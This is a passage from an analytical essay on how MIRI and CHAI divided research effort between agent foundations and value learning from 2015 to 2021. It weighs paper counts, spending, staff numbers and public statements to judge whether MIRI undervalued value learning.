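The number of technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop. A researcher commenting on their post argued that excluding work that would soon have appeared anyway would remove most of the CHAI papers from the list. Applying that test to the tables would reduce CHAI's total, but it would require guessing what its researchers would have done without the centre.

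Published counts also differ in what they cover. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three academic databases for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90 per cent of sampled results were relevant. They found that value alignment was still a small topic but was growing strongly. This agrees with CHAI's growth in the tables, though their count covers the whole academic literature. They had no category for agent foundations, so their results can't show whether value learning was ahead of it or behind it. They also warned that much of the interesting research appeared only as preprints or blog posts.

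*Whose Safety?* (2026) does have a category for agent foundations, which made up 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 and only 0.6 per cent in 2025. The 2020 share may represent very few papers, so it is weak evidence of a strong field, even though it leaves out MIRI's unpublished work. Six papers out of 34 would give that share, and 19 out of 34 would give the 55.9 per cent reported for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The paper treats shares based on fewer than 50 papers in a year as unstable. The later decline is too large to be explained by a few papers, but it mostly falls outside the period in the tables and reflects the rapid growth of research on language models.

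A count by topic would also depend on how someone grouped the topics. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes five clusters that Kirchner and colleagues found in the alignment literature. Their "value alignment" cluster is wider than the narrow count here, because it includes ways to stop AI systems from acting against human preferences as well as work on understanding and extracting those preferences. Their "foundational" cluster is wider than agent foundations, because it includes work on what a system's training gives it an incentive to do. So even a complete count of these clusters would not match either column of the tables.

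### Yearly reviews and staff lists

The yearly reviews describe individual pieces of research, so they are useful for checking particular assumptions. *2018 ai safety literature review and charity* describes its writer's earlier view that MIRI's 2016 turn towards machine learning was a mistake. It concludes from MIRI's published research and its review of 2017 that MIRI had changed direction less than the writer expected.

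That casts some doubt on the assumption that the machine-learning agenda took half of MIRI's research time in late 2016. If it took only a quarter, MIRI's narrow value-learning total would fall by $0.11 million and its agent-foundations total would rise by $0.22 million. The overall ratio by money would rise from 2.3 to 2.4. But published papers are an imperfect test, because researchers may have spent months on the agenda without producing anything they thought worth publishing. MIRI's low scores for progress on error tolerance and value specification fit that explanation.

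*AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* covers public work from 2019 and some from 2018. It focuses on articles with conceptual insights and mostly leaves out those that only improved measured performance. This suits theoretical papers better than long series of experiments, so a count of the articles would probably favour agent foundations. But the review also leaves out private research, which biases the count against agent foundations. It is a good guide to new public work, but it can't show how MIRI spent its money.

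Staff lists include people who published nothing, but they are less useful when someone assigns a whole institute to one subject. In 2020 CHAI had about 30 graduate students and postdocs, and MIRI had an estimated 16 researchers. Counting everyone at CHAI as a value-learning researcher and everyone at MIRI as an agent-foundations researcher would put value learning ahead by nearly two to one. Under the main assumptions, the 2020 totals are about nine researcher-years for value learning and six for agent foundations.

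The 2025 analysis of the AI safety field's growth, by contrast, gives a higher figure, with ten full-time equivalents at MIRI under agent foundations. If that were correct for every year from 2018 to 2021, the total would be 40 researcher-years, compared with 22 in the main estimate and 34 in the high one. Agent foundations would then have received about 1.4 times as much researcher time as narrow value learning. Ten is probably too high, though, because the analysis lists no separate group for MIRI's software-heavy programme.

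## What the spending shows about whether value learning was undervalued

The complaint is that agent-foundations researchers undervalued value learning, but the totals only show what their institutes spent. MIRI's small share could reflect a low opinion of the problem, a belief that reliable reasoning had to come first, or a decision to leave the work to people better placed to do it. MIRI's staff explained their priorities publicly several times, mostly in 2016. Their statements support parts of all three explanations but don't settle whether they chose well.

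### Where critics made the charge

Two people raised versions of the charge that MIRI undervalued value learning in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, a public question session in October 2016. One asked what use it would be to prove that an AI system would do X, and only X, through any number of self-improvements if nobody knew how to choose the right X. Such a system might reliably make paperclips for a billion generations. The other, a lawyer, worried that MIRI was overlooking the legal system's huge record of judgements about fairness as a resource for value learning.

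On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people in AI safety, an advocate of IRL complained about the attention given to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power. A search for the term returned 634 results on LessWrong and one on a popular machine-learning forum. But these counts only measure discussion among LessWrong's users, most of whom never worked at MIRI.

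Daniel Dewey made a more developed criticism in 2017, when he led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. He thought it was more promising to use human examples and feedback to train systems to reason as people do, and he saw little for agent foundations to add if that worked. He also noticed that a few prominent AI researchers strongly supported MIRI's ideas about value specification and corrigibility, while its work on agent design had far fewer advocates. In his view, MIRI put most of its effort into the part of its programme that outside experts found least convincing.

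The best evidence that value learning was undervalued comes from MIRI, which called value specification a low priority for 2015. Soares also left learning what people want off his list of five big open problems where he hoped to see serious progress within five years. The closest item was how to identify what a goal refers to in a system's model of the world. For example, a system built to produce diamond must still recognise carbon after it learns that atoms have nuclei.

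In October 2016 Soares wrote that MIRI concentrated more on how AI systems reason and plan than on their goals. He said that choosing X involved big difficulties, but "that's not where my biggest concerns are". He worried more that people would learn to build a misaligned general AI well before they learned to build an aligned one. MIRI's director therefore ranked the problem below others, though he didn't call it unimportant.

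### MIRI's reasons for its priorities

Soares argued mainly that finding a design that is "alignable in the first place" should come before value learning. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* quotes this argument from the 2014 agenda. Correctly learned values don't help if a system doesn't reliably pursue its goals.

In 2017 Soares compared early mistakes in AI design to a decision made in the early 1970s to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. The choice seemed minor, but it was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Soares expected a poor understanding of how a system reasons to cause similar trouble, because developers would find it hard to put together a solution late in a project. The comparison shows that small early choices can cause serious problems later, but not that those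 choices will be about reasoning. A wrong assumption about how people reveal their preferences could be just as hard to remove.

MIRI also thought the first general AI systems wouldn't need a full account of human values, and by that reasoning the most ambitious kind of value learning could wait. Soares believed that teaching a machine every detail of what people collectively value would take an enormous effort over several generations. Rob Bensinger, MIRI's research communications manager, said in the October session that early systems should have limited abilities and modest goals.

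But a system with a modest task still has to work out what its operators mean, and MIRI acknowledged that problem. It told the lawyer that legal texts would supply plenty of data about human values, but that it was more interested in how to design a system that could learn from such data to act as intended. That design problem is central to value learning. MIRI added that it also had to study corrigibility, because a system must accept correction before it has finished learning.

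The remaining reason was that others could do the work. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, Soares described the overall strategy as "do research that we think others won't do". In its September 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2016) said its role was to solve parts of the alignment problem that suited neither industry nor universities. It also described an optimistic future in which AI researchers in general would soon start working on error tolerance and value specification.

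Soares was more explicit in another version of the appeal. He wanted MIRI to help ensure that it was possible to align the first general AI systems, and he expected the wider research community to be better suited to aligning them after that. He said that MIRI's part wasn't necessarily more important or more difficult. This is the clearest statement that MIRI could give a problem little time and still value it. It also fits what he and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen said when asked what would make them give up on MIRI, which was that they would think MIRI less important if universities and companies were going to do the necessary research anyway.

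The timing weakens this explanation. The 2014 agenda treated value specification as a neglected problem. By July 2015 MIRI could have pointed to Stuart Russell and Owain Evans, who had both just won grants for value learning, but their projects were only beginning. Soares's fullest statements about dividing the work come from late 2016, when CHAI already existed, so they are better evidence of what he thought then than of why MIRI did so little value learning in 2015.

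### Why a small share is weak evidence of low regard

On all these accounts, we would expect MIRI to spend little on value learning in 2015. Suppose an institute that thinks little of a problem has a 90 per cent chance of giving it a small share, and one that values the problem but wants to do other work first has an 80 per cent chance. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely, and then learned that the share was small, should raise the probability of low regard only from 50 to 53 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both explanations make a small share likely.

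An organisation may also give a problem a small share of its effort because others are already funding it. An institute might think two problems deserve ten researcher-years each, when others already supply nine for the first and none for the second. If it has 11 researcher-years of its own, it should put one into the first and ten into the second. The first then gets 9 per cent of the institute's effort, although the institute considers the two equally important. MIRI's narrow share in 2017 was also about 9 per cent, and by then CHAI was at work. This explanation is much weaker for 2015.

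MIRI's small size also explains part of the gap, but not all of it. MIRI reported a budget of only $950,000 for 2014. (The combined totals assume $1.1 million for that year, but correcting this would barely change the ratios.) With about four researchers in 2015, it couldn't cover everything well. Even so, an equal split among the agenda's six topics would have given each of them 17 per cent of the research time, and value learning got about 5 per cent.

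Recruitment seems to have limited MIRI more than money did in 2016. MIRI reported raising $2.29 million that year and spending $1.75 million, and had said it expected to underspend because it had hired fewer researchers than planned. It still described itself as short of funds because it wanted reserves for growth. It looked for people with the mathematical intuition to turn vague problems into formal ones, and for people who could write up results quickly. Someone who wanted to run experiments with robots and human teachers probably had better options at a university. But MIRI chose those hiring criteria, so the make-up of its staff partly reflected its own priorities.

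Because costs differ, spending can overstate or understate the attention a field received. In these totals it overstates the attention that theorists received, even though theory usually needs less equipment and computing time than experiments. A researcher-year cost about $360,000 in agent foundations and about $150,000 in narrow value learning, where doctoral students did much of the work. Value learning can also be theoretical and cheap. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* asks, for instance, whether a method of learning from human feedback would be guaranteed to arrive at a good reward function if it ran forever, which can be answered with mathematics and without a laboratory.

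Some interest in value learning cost almost nothing and would not appear in any budget. The discussion under Armstrong (2016), *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, ran to 29 comments, including eight by Paul Christiano and four by Jessica Taylor of MIRI. It is only weak evidence of interest among MIRI's other researchers, though, because Taylor was already leading the agenda closest to the subject.

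Progress on a topic is no better a guide to how highly MIRI valued it. In 2016 MIRI made more progress on Vingean reflection, a lower priority that year, than on value specification, a higher one. It had lowered the priority of Vingean reflection partly because it doubted that there were easy results left to find without further advances in logical uncertainty or decision theory. That was a judgement about timing, and it does not show that MIRI had a low opinion of the topic, which was part of its core programme.

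Open Philanthropy's grants are the clearest example of why spending is a poor guide to opinion. In 2017 Dewey thought agent foundations research had only about a 10 per cent chance of significantly helping people to build aligned AI systems, even if it reached maturity. He still favoured supporting some of it, because he thought other funders were likely to neglect it and Open Philanthropy's money could make more difference there. MIRI could also use more money to expand, whereas other safety research tended to need a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time as well. He was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow, yet Open Philanthropy went on to commit another $14.1 million to it. Anyone judging by those grants alone would have badly overestimated his opinion of the research. The grants also can't show what MIRI's researchers thought of value learning, because Open Philanthropy, not MIRI,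 decided how much money CHAI received.

### What happened in 2016 and 2017

The two years after 2015 are a better test, because MIRI's narrow share rose to about 15 per cent and then fell to 9. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation.

| Explanation for the small share in 2015 | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI had a low opinion of value learning | Little change | Little change |
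| Reasoning had to come first | Little change until the theory was much further on | Little change |
| Others were better placed | A fall, as Russell's group took up the subject | A further fall |
| MIRI's researchers followed their own interests | A rise, after new people joined | A fall, if those people left |

None of the first three explanations fits what MIRI did in 2016. That year it assigned half its team to the machine-learning agenda, which it first called "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems", even though Russell's group had already taken up the subject.

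Each explanation can be revised to fit the evidence. MIRI could have held a low opinion of value learning and started the agenda for other reasons, and Bensinger gave two. First, researchers at OpenAI and Google had become more interested in long-term safety, which made building links with them more useful. Second, more money was going into AI, which made general AI more likely to arrive soon, so research that could help quickly became more attractive. Neither reason implies that MIRI had come to think more highly of value learning.

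Taylor defended the agenda against the objection that others would do this work. She said its topics were still neglected and that good early research could give others something to build on, though some of the topics might have received attention anyway, perhaps much later. The argument about order is harder to defend. MIRI made a breakthrough on reasoning in 2016 with logical induction, but Soares said it called for little change in direction.

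Soares's account of the new agenda fits the fourth explanation. He, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein drafted the 2014 agenda when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch wrote the new one after they joined. MIRI had been thinking about some of the new agenda's research problems for a while, though they weren't in the earlier document, and others reflected differences in intuition between the researchers. Taylor said she would find it hard to think about alignment at all without asking how people might use feedback to train a system to do good things. MIRI's regard for value learning therefore depended on the views of researchers who disagreed, and it changed when the staff changed.

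MIRI's 2017 forecast of limited progress on value specification is weaker evidence than it seems, because MIRI also lowered its forecasts for error tolerance and logical uncertainty, and none of the forecasts covered its private research.

MIRI's forecasts are more revealing. In early 2017, its senior staff concluded that general AI was likely to arrive sooner than they had thought, and they considered it more likely than before to resemble existing machine learning. By Bensinger's reasoning, this should have strengthened the case for Taylor's agenda. But the agenda ended after she and LaVictoire left, and most of the new researchers came from agent foundations.

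This history fits a mild form of the charge that value learning was undervalued. MIRI's leaders ranked value learning below the theory of reasoning, and the institute returned to that ranking after the colleagues who disagreed had left. Little evidence supports the harsher claim that they thought the problem trivial or not worth solving. Their strategy did include leaving work to others, but that explains their choices in 2017 much better than those in 2015.

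### Records that would separate the explanations

MIRI's job applications would probably be the most informative. If MIRI turned away strong candidates in value learning in 2016 and 2017, when it was spending less than planned, that would be good evidence that it held the field in low regard. If hardly anyone applied, a shortage of people would be the better explanation. MIRI had wanted more recruits for the machine-learning agenda, so it also matters whether candidates declined its offers or it never made any.

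The staff's rough time logs are a poor measure of total effort, but they could show failed attempts. Three months spent on a value-learning problem in 2015 without producing a paper would suggest that MIRI cared about the subject but found it too hard. The logs might also show whether Taylor stopped working on her agenda before or after she decided to leave.

Early drafts of the 2014 agenda would show which problems Soares and his colleagues left out, and perhaps why. Notes from that time would be better evidence than explanations from 2016, because CHAI's founding could not have influenced them. MIRI shared a grant with Russell's group, so the two must also have discussed who would do what. If they agreed that Berkeley would take the lead on value learning, their correspondence should record the agreement and its date.
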